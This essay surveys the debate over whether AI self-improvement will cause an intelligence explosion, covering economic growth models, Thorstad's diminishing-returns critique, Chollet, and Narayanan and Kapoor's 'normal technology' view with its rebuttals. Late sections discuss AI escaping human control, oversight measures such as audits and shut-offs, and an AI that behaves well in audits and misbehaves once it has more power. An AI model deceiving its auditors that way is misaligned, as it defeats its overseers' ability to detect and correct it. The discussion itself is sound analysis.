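That margin is less reassuring than it looks, because raising the requirement tenfold assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of equipment. Ten thousand times as many physicists may all queue for the same particle accelerator. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the related assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. At some point research may not divide into any more useful tasks. The paper still concludes that automating research would probably produce a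 technological explosion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average pace of progress doesn't depend on the slowest field. Even with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, the world could make a century's worth of progress overall if mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough. Where experiments are scarce, AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing the most informative ones, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. This reply is convincing for fields that depend mostly on thought, but less so for the technologies that would change daily life, because a new battery or drug has to work in the physical world.

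"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a century of progress in a decade by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Less than four years would separate the first non-stop flight across the Pacific from the first footprints on the Moon. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

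Faster technological progress would not make people think faster or parliaments meet more often. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that technology advances at its historical pace from 1925, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Such a world would be in serious trouble even if no company or AI system had a decisive lead.

### The economic loop

Faster research can also pay for itself. Better AI produces more goods and services, and the extra income pays for more chips and training data, which make AI better still. Today's economy has a weaker version of this loop, because a firm can spend its profits on another factory but can't manufacture the workers it needs. To the extent that AI can do those workers' tasks, buying chips adds to the workforce.

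In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this loop and the feedback between fields of research in a model of the whole economy. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the economic and technological loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

In a simplified version of the condition, suppose AI does a share *f* of the tasks in every sector, and the amount of AI labour rises by 1%. The work done in each sector then rises by about *f*%. Some of this work produces better algorithms, some produces better chips, and some produces income that buys more chips. Suppose each 1% of extra work adds *s*% to AI labour through these three routes combined. The original 1% increase in AI labour then leads to a further increase of about (*f* × *s*)%.

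If *f* × *s* is one half, the later rounds add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the original push, so the total effect is twice that push. If it is nine tenths, the total effect is ten times the original push. Above 1, each round is bigger than the one before and growth becomes explosive. Diminishing returns make *s* smaller, because extra research adds less to AI labour when ideas are hard to find.

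The same four economists explain their results without equations in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Using estimates of research returns from past data, they find that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. At this threshold, *s* in the simplified version is about 7.7. Automating 8% of tasks only doubles the growth rate, so most of the effect comes just before the threshold. Automating chip research has several times the effect of automating the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly for chips than elsewhere.

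In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. The useful part of this result is the acceleration in the years before. Other settings give very different dates. If the feedback loops are only just strong enough for output to run away, it may take many decades to do so.

The 13% figure depends heavily on how the model combines tasks. It assumes that doubling the work done on automated tasks always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce human work becomes. In this model, each doubling of a hospital's diagnoses would improve its output by the same percentage, even if it never added a surgeon. In a real hospital, patients would queue for surgery, and further diagnoses would soon be nearly worthless. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such bottlenecks and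 that these are important to the economics of AI. They also show that AI could still produce explosive growth if it took over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Machines have taken over far more than 13% of the tasks that people did in 1800, and growth did not explode. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those machines did very little research, but it suggests that 13% would be too low a threshold for an economy in which some essential tasks still need people.

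*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth surges more easily than expected in GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI investment and automation. A similar result from another model is some support for a broad acceleration, though economic models of automation can agree because they share assumptions. The investment half of the loop is already visible in an estimate, cited by Davidson and colleagues, that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Companies can buy chips for a while with money from investors who expect future returns, but the loop closes only if the chips produce enough extra output to pay for the next round.

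### The years it takes to build things

One objection is that chip factories, power plants and laboratories take years to build, so a feedback loop that depends on building them cannot complete a cycle in a week. A thousand brilliant engineers can improve the plans for a power station, but it still needs land, permits and concrete.

People who expect a broad acceleration accept this, and it is one reason they do not predict a sudden jump. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, in which AI systems design robots and direct the human workers who build them. Once robots can do nearly all skilled physical work, they expect an industrial explosion, in which robots mine the materials and build the factories and power plants needed to make more robots and chips. Based on how fast manufacturers now build factories and robots, they estimate that output could double every few years,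 or even every few months.

Even at the slow end of that range, an industrial base that doubled every two years would be 32 times as large after a decade and about a thousand times as large after two. Construction delays would prevent an explosion that takes weeks, but not this slower one. They would also give governments and rival firms more time to respond, which makes a takeover by one company less likely.

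Energy would not stop the growth early. Human energy use equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times our current energy use. They also cite solar panels as an example of how an industry can grow. Since 1976, the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold and installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, doubling about every three years.

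The solar example suggests that rapid growth can last a long time, but solar power was a tiny industry that could draw workers, glass and money from a much larger economy. In an industrial explosion, suppliers, including mines and ports, would have to grow as fast as the industries that depend on them. Robots would also have to replace people in nearly all of this work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. They think the main problem is controlling the robots' movements, which better AI should solve, and they expect mass production to make robots cheaper. If some essential physical tasks can't be automated for decades, human labour will still limit how fast the factories can multiply.

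A broad acceleration could also let one country dominate the others, even if every AI company had equally good software. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that industry would grow fastest where governments could keep savings high and ignore environmental rules. Authoritarian countries may find both easier, and when output doubles every year or two, a small difference in growth rates quickly becomes a large gap in output.

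## The case that self-improvement meets diminishing returns

A rapid rise and a broad acceleration both depend on a feedback loop that keeps speeding up. Some critics accept that AI could improve itself but expect the loop to slow down, because each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. Thorstad (2024) makes this case at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

### What Thorstad doubts

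Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that AI agents will improve their own general intelligence, which will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. This growth will continue until it causes a break in human history, after which our fate will depend largely on how we deal with agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than us. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom he cites, set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level.

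Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, though other sceptics dispute both. He doubts the claims about how fast intelligence would grow. At 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. Most advocates therefore assume singular growth, which Thorstad calls hyperbolic. In Bostrom's version, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

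The growth also has to last. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which it became infinite in 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites instead has the population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that advocates of the intelligence explosion have to show that AI will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude, which is much harder than showing that it is accelerating now.

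Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the advocates because he considers their claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability. If a hypothesis starts with a 1% chance of being true, evidence that is ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false raises that chance to only about 9%. A few suggestive considerations, or a demonstration that explosive growth is physically possible, therefore do not meet that burden.

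The reasoning is sound, but people can reasonably disagree about the starting figure. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, cites analyses in which the world economy has grown faster than exponentially over the very long run, and says a very large increase in intelligence along the way would be unsurprising if that pattern continued. Thorstad's population example is a fair answer, since population once followed the same kind of curve but no longer does.

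### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, because the easiest discoveries are made first and the rest take more work. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

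Even slightly diminishing returns can limit how far many rounds of self-improvement go. If the gains in Chalmers's series of machines started at 10% but each gain was one twentieth smaller than the one before, no machine would ever be more than about seven times as intelligent as the original designers.

Thorstad thinks AI researchers could escape part of the problem, because one reason research gets harder is that people have to learn more before they can contribute, and AI systems are very good at absorbing knowledge. But the easy discoveries would be gone for AI researchers too.

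*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity is falling sharply in a range of industries, products and firms. The paper treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. One of its main examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate is the same, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor.

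Over the period Thorstad gives, 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. Each doubling in the number of transistors therefore took about 14% more research effort than the one before.

Whether 14% is a serious obstacle depends on where the extra researchers come from. Chip companies had to hire people, but AI can supply its own researchers. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and that the next doubling takes 14% more work than the last. Twice as many researchers would finish that work in 57% of the time the last doubling took, so progress would speed up even though ideas are getting harder to find. Progress would slow down if the next doubling took more than twice as much work. With three times as much work, for example, it would take one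 and a half times as long.

A comment below *Summary* makes the same point in general terms. Diminishing returns slow growth only if research effort does not rise fast enough to offset them. That seems right, and it makes Moore's law an awkward example for sceptics, because the difficulty rose so slowly compared with what the chips could do. (Of course, more transistors don't by themselves produce more chip designers.)

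The reply assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, doubts this in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He looked at experiments in which many AI agents work in parallel and found that adding agents speeds up work on many problems but helps much less on harder ones, and that the gains may stop altogether. He admits there are fewer experiments than he would like. If the pattern holds for AI research, a company with a million AI researchers would get far less than a million times the useful work of one.

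The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have applied the argument to AI. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 essay, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, but also that AI progress has accelerated. Progress can accelerate despite rising costs as long as spending rises faster, so the dispute is about how long spending can keep outpacing costs and whether AI's own work can replace some of that spending.

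### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A loop can also slow down because one part is hard to improve. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine tenths of the steps in a process can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. For example, a ten-hour job still takes an hour if nine of its hours are eliminated.

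Thorstad expects several such bottlenecks. Computer scientists have worked on search methods and neural networks for decades, so the best current methods may be close to the best possible. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power, which can't plausibly all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Training data may be another bottleneck. As Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains, AI systems can write useful practice problems for their successors in mathematics and programming, because checking an answer in those fields is easier than finding it. But a company that wanted its AI to learn how to run a hospital might still have to wait for data from real patients.

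The argument gives better support for a slowdown in growth than for a stop. Thorstad first says that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but sums up by saying that even one would "halt an intelligence explosion". The ten-hour job shows why the stronger claim doesn't follow. If AI research ran ten times faster and never sped up again, five years of progress would take six months, which still counts as an intelligence explosion.

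Thorstad's example of a physical limit is the end of Moore's law, which most forecasters he cites expected within this decade. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips with more of them need so much power that they risk overheating. New factories cost billions of dollars. He argues that any route to better AI will run into similar limits, and that growth will slow at least while people look for a way around them. This is almost certainly true eventually, but it is a weaker argument against fast growth over the next few orders of magnitude, because we cannot infer from limits on transistor size how much better software can get.

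### More computing power, but how much more intelligence?

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed computer chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

Thorstad also points to transistor counts. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows less than proportionally with hardware, then exponential growth in intelligence requires hardware to grow faster than exponentially. Hyperbolic growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster still.

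The evidence from games does less damage to the case for an intelligence explosion than it seems to, because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites advocates to propose a better measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, which is fair because they talk about orders of magnitude.

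An advocate can also argue for an intelligence explosion without measuring intelligence. The commenter below *Summary* who defends growing research effort thinks the strongest arguments are about the cost of research. If AI makes a year of a researcher's work much cheaper, and cheaper research lowers the cost again, the total amount of intellectual work could grow by orders of magnitude. The commenter concedes that no individual system would have to be orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person, so the argument supports a collective superintelligence but doesn't answer Thorstad's doubts about a single vast mind.

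### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad thinks the two best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis do not meet the burden of proof. One of them, Chalmers's, needs the proportionality thesis, which ties the ability to design intelligent systems to the designer's intelligence. Chalmers supports the thesis by saying that a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to an even larger increase in the next generation. Thorstad points out that this only restates the thesis. Chalmers's only other evidence is the example of Turing and the average person.

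The Turing example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is an especially poor test of whether returns diminish. Using it also means equating intelligence with design ability, yet some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not design computers. The next step of the argument requires Turing's machines to design things themselves, and it isn't obvious that they could. These objections are convincing, but they leave open whether the thesis is true of AI systems today.

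Bostrom's argument depends on recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, staying low for a long time. Thorstad accepts some of Bostrom's scenarios as plausible, such as engineers quickly improving the first computer emulation of a human brain, training a system on the whole Library of Congress, or giving it better hardware. But he sees no reason to think any of these gains would be large and lasting enough to produce superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent.

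Thorstad says that Bostrom simply restates the core hope of the hypothesis in two other places. Bostrom suggests that a single clever software insight could produce superintelligence, and that a system whose general reasoning became good enough could apply it to its own design and improve rapidly. Both are possible, but describing a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. This criticism still applies to the first suggestion, but it applies less to the second than it did when Thorstad wrote, because AI systems now do a substantial share of AI research. That is evidence that they can work on their own improvement, though it doesn't follow that the improvement will keep accelerating.

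Thorstad's most effective criticism is historical. To get singular growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by imagining a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says is roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. But Bloom and colleagues found that it took 18 times the effort to keep chips improving at the same rate, so recalcitrance rose. Bostrom also has to assume that doubling hardware doubles intelligence, which few people would accept.

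### Chollet and the steady pace of science

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) comes to a similar view by looking at science as a whole. He points out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to tools such as computers, which speed up later discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially. Yet he thinks that scientific progress has been roughly linear, and that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before.

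He illustrates this with a simple model of a new field that contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with the same amount of effort available, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher scores 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet imagines an AI that gets faster with every discovery, while the discoveries get exponentially smaller. Its total knowledge approaches a ceiling, so its speed levels off and its rate of progress falls towards zero. To keep progress steady, it would need exponentially more computing power.

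The conclusion follows largely from the assumptions. A finite supply of discoveries must run out eventually, and the model cannot show whether AI research is near the beginning or end of its supply. Chollet concedes that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain. His averages also don't fit a steady exponential decline very well, since they fall by 61% and then by only 21%.

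In a 2017 essay, Chollet objected to the concept of intelligence that the explosion argument relies on. He explains why in an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. He says people who expect an explosion treat intelligence as a property of a brain alone, like the height of a building. Chollet thinks it comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together, and that it also requires a suitable problem. In his view, Einstein achieved what he did because a genius met a big problem at the right time. Many people of similar ability never have that luck, so their brains are not what limits them, and improving their brains would not help much.

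This is a plausible explanation of why clever people often achieve little. It is less persuasive for AI systems that do research, because a company can choose their problems for them. If someone could have made a million copies of the young Einstein and given each a different physics problem, Einstein's success would probably have depended less on luck.

Chollet returns to the pace of science in another part of the interview (AI Podcast Clips, *François Chollet*), citing work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past century or more. The ratings show no exponential rise in any field. Chollet compares a self-improving system to a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it goes. Air resistance still limits its speed, and if you removed the air, something else would limit it. He calls this an intuition rather than a mathematical proof.

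He also suggests that society adjusts the resources it gives to science to keep progress linear, because people expect linear progress. This weakens his case, because the steady pace would then depend partly on how many researchers society is willing to pay for. A sudden supply of cheap AI researchers could change that pace.

Later results bear most directly on Chollet's claims about bodies and surroundings. Language models have no bodies and learn mostly from text. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel marveling that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. A mind can evidently achieve a lot with a very limited environment, at least in mathematics. Medicine and engineering depend much more on the physical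 world, so the result is weaker evidence against Chollet's argument in those fields.

Chollet's more recent statements are mainly about how to build general intelligence. He designed ARC, a series of tests of whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison, he called the first version the simplest possible test of this ability and said that passing it shows the ability is "non-zero". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that simply making models bigger has reached its limits and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems.

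In March 2026 he discussed his search for such a system on the Lightcone podcast episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026). He also discussed the launch of ARC's third version, which tests how efficiently AI learns in new environments. The best AI score at launch was about 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's model had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Adaptation to new problems is therefore improving quickly, whether because of scale or new methods, but the scores can't show whether the next improvement will be harder to find.

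### Fast but limited gains

Thorstad rejects the idea of sustained growth through many orders of magnitude, but not the idea of a burst of rapid progress. He allows that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond what we know.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could still quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety. Suppose, for example, that AI research made systems ten times as capable in a year, on some agreed scale, and then progress nearly stopped. The singularity hypothesis would be false, but governments would have had only a year to prepare.

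In the discussion below *Summary*, two commenters disagree about whether a break with the past requires sustained growth. One asks why an explosion would have to last longer than a few days. The other, defending the paper, answers that without sustained growth we would get something like the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The first replies that the break comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents and no longer control their own future.

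Even a modest lead in intelligence might be enough for AI to escape human control, but someone still has to explain how being less intelligent than AI would put humans under its control. Thorstad thinks this is harder to explain without an intelligence explosion, partly because rivals and governments would have more time to react. Systems with more ordinary advantages, such as skill at hacking or persuasion, might do great damage, but showing that they could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it takes a further argument.

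Naam also distinguishes rapid progress from an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates from 2026 data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He still expects AI to advance incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he could be making the same mistake.

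## The case that AI is a normal technology

Thorstad and Naam argue about how fast AI can improve itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this speed matters much less than either side of that argument supposes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that AI changes the world only when people build products from it and reorganise their work around those products. They expect this to take decades, even if the models improve arbitrarily fast.

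Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, though their word "normal" has misled many readers. They compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of their essay. They call it normal because they think it will affect society as electricity and the internet did, through a long series of human decisions that people can influence at every step. The label is also partly a recommendation to treat AI as a tool and keep control of it.

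They also accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since their argument doesn't depend on progress slowing down. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they say it will look pretty much like 2025.

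### Four stages

The essay treats progress in AI methods, the development of applications, and adoption as three separate stages. Narayanan's 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, splits adoption into two stages, for a total of four.

| Stage | Example from software engineering | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models get better at writing code | Computing power, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
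| Applications | Companies turn the models into coding agents, which write and test programs with little help | Reliability, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn which tasks to hand over | How fast people change their habits |
| Adaptation | Firms might start making their own software instead of buying it | Reorganising companies, retraining workers and changing laws |

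Electricity is their main evidence that the last stage takes decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, electrification hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners had swapped steam for electric power but kept the old layout, in which one big engine drove every machine through belts and gears. Productivity rose when they rearranged the whole factory as an assembly line, which they could do because electric power can go anywhere. They also had to hire and train workers differently. Narayanan thinks that companies hoping to use AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers are repeating the factory owners' mistake.

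Software engineering shows how a much better model can leave most of a job unchanged. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build and understanding the result well enough to take responsibility for it. If AI did all the coding and debugging instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer could do one and a half times as much work, and no further improvement in coding would raise that figure. This is Thorstad's bottleneck argument applied to the AI company's customers, and it depends on the claim that AI can't do the other two thirds.

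### Where mistakes are expensive

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors do the most harm. In earlier work they helped list about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these uses still relied on simple, decades-old methods, because it is hard to test a complicated model for every situation in which it will be used.

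Their best example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

AI also learns more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving made more realistic trips possible and those trips produced better data. But this took over two decades, because it wasn't safe to put thousands of cars that drove badly on the roads to gather data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to put similar limits on experiments with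 drugs or economic policy.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because their software needed far more data than a person does, and that later AI systems may need much less. This reply is good where the obstacle is a lack of practice, but weaker where a single trial takes a long time, as in medicine.

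### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor object to placing animals, humans and future AI systems along a single line of increasing intelligence, as people who expect superintelligence often do. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to draw the line. They also think it measures the wrong thing, because the rest of the world is affected by power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ very little biologically from our distant ancestors, but our knowledge and tools let us alter the planet's climate. In that sense we are already superintelligent compared with them, and AI is one more tool that adds to our power.

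Narayanan and Kapoor argue that for humans to lose control, AI systems would first have to turn their growing capabilities into power. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent this, so they try to ensure that an extremely powerful AI would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from getting that much power, using established engineering methods such as audits, automatic shut-offs, and limiting a program's access to what its task requires. They predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

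The comparison with our ancestors shows that tools can raise power enormously while brains stay the same, but not that brains make no difference. Chimpanzees surrounded by all the tools of a modern city would still not run a power station.

The AI Futures Project answers the complaint about definitions with a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a very long, very thin snake is larger than a person, or whether a person standing on a train is larger than the train alone, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. The comparison shows that we can speak of superintelligence without an exact scale. It doesn't answer the argument about power, because a huge lead in intelligence could still bring only a modest lead in power.

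### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers far outclass humans at chess, where fast calculation decides the game, and that a human working with a chess program can hardly improve on its moves. They think few real-world tasks are like this. In many tasks, they expect human experts to be close to the irreducible error, which is the error that remains however well anyone reasons because the outcome depends partly on chance. Narayanan compares these tasks to predicting the exact weather a year ahead, which no amount of intelligence would make possible.

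Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two tasks. The first is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is persuading people to act against their own self-interest, which does not cover all persuasion. They discuss an experiment in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and they point out that people often give to charity anyway.

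Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that life on the African savanna never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is little reason to think we have reached the limit of forecasting skill. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they weren't talking about biology. A forecasting team owes its skill to training, data and tools, and AI can improve those too. That is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the AI it is competing against, it can copy the AI's answer and never lose. The prediction is meaningful only if the team is limited to simple tools, as the original essay suggests.

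### When AI helps with its own adoption

Unlike an electric motor, an AI system might be able to redesign the factory it is installed in. The AI Futures Project thinks AI is unusually easy to adopt because it is general and, in some ways, similar to a person. A lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal, without waiting for her firm to buy or install anything. AI companies would use it first, since they understand it best and face little regulation. Once they had superintelligence, it could help them with other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

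Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a new medical treatment often needs clinical trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

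In his keynote, Narayanan adds an argument about reliability. Suppose an AI agent completes 70% of its tasks. A company can hand those tasks over if the agent always succeeds on the same 70%, but if its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check everything. He and his colleagues tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

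The point about reliability explains well why firms haven't handed more work to AI so far. It applies less to a superintelligence, which might be reliable as well as capable and could advise every firm on how to reorganise. Clinical trials would still take years, but some bureaucratic procedures might not. The prediction about persuasion matters here because an AI no more persuasive than a good lobbyist will not easily convince a government to drop its rules.

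### Competition and caution

The AI Futures Project also says that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a prediction tool, while its doctors are already asking ChatGPT about their treatment plans. In *AI 2027*, adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military matters most, and each fears falling behind a rival.

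Narayanan and Kapoor argue that industries have often competed by neglecting safety, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers once did, and that regulation ended those races by making companies pay for the harm they caused. Among self-driving car companies, the more cautious have done better. Waymo has the best safety record and leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race either, because a country that allows unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons.

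These examples are reassuring about products whose failures people can see. They are less reassuring about social media, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite as a case where the harm was hard to trace and neither the market nor regulators did enough. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because they say it needs a deeper study of its own. That is a large omission, because in *AI 2027*, fear of losing a military race makes governments give up their caution.

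### Tools that act alone

AI adds to human power only as long as humans direct it. If a company gives an AI system a goal and lets it act alone, the system may gain power that no person shares. Narayanan describes the future as a race between humans who use AI and AI systems that act by themselves. He thinks we can make sure the humans win, but that it will take hard political work. Some people imagine AI systems owning companies and firing people. Narayanan replies that such a world would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI had good goals, so we should prevent it rather than rely on those goals to make it safe.

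In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on the market, arguing that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This argument holds only while AI makes many errors. If it became very reliable, a company that still paid people to supervise it would be slower and more expensive than a rival that didn't, and the market would reward giving up control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, saying that a rule requiring a person to approve every decision usually either leads the person to approve decisions without checking them or loses out to a less safe alternative. Their lighter methods, such as audits and monitoring, would therefore have to be enough, and governments would have to require them where companies had no reason to pay for them.

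A system might also behave well in every audit and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. A robot that waited for more power before misbehaving would not be caught this way. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of deception an ordinary engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. The AI Futures Project worries about a system much cleverer than its examiners, for which ordinary engineering offers no precedent.

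### Their response to 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but thought the risks were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers. A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without first having to reorganise a company.

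Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Automated tools have been better than any human at finding certain security flaws for years, and they came to help mainly defenders, who had them too and knew their own systems better. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They want governments to fund resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think restricting who can have powerful AI would delay its spread by a few months at most, since freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

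This concession is important because it means their timetable of decades covers AI's benefits and its effects on jobs but not all of its harms. AI could cause a sudden and enormous disaster while most companies are still learning to use it.

In his July keynote, Narayanan said he takes recursive self-improvement seriously but isn't "losing sleep over" it. He points out that the phrase could mean an AI that tunes its successor's settings by trial and error, or one that replaces all the world's AI researchers. In the near term, he expects it to help mainly with things that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity. But Chan and colleagues' argument about millions of copies depends on efficiency.

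Narayanan also said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific invention. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians can check a proof, so this fits his distinction between tasks that are easy and hard to verify, but it makes his judgement about invention look less secure. An August 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor argues from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In October, Narayanan discussed the normal-technology view on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

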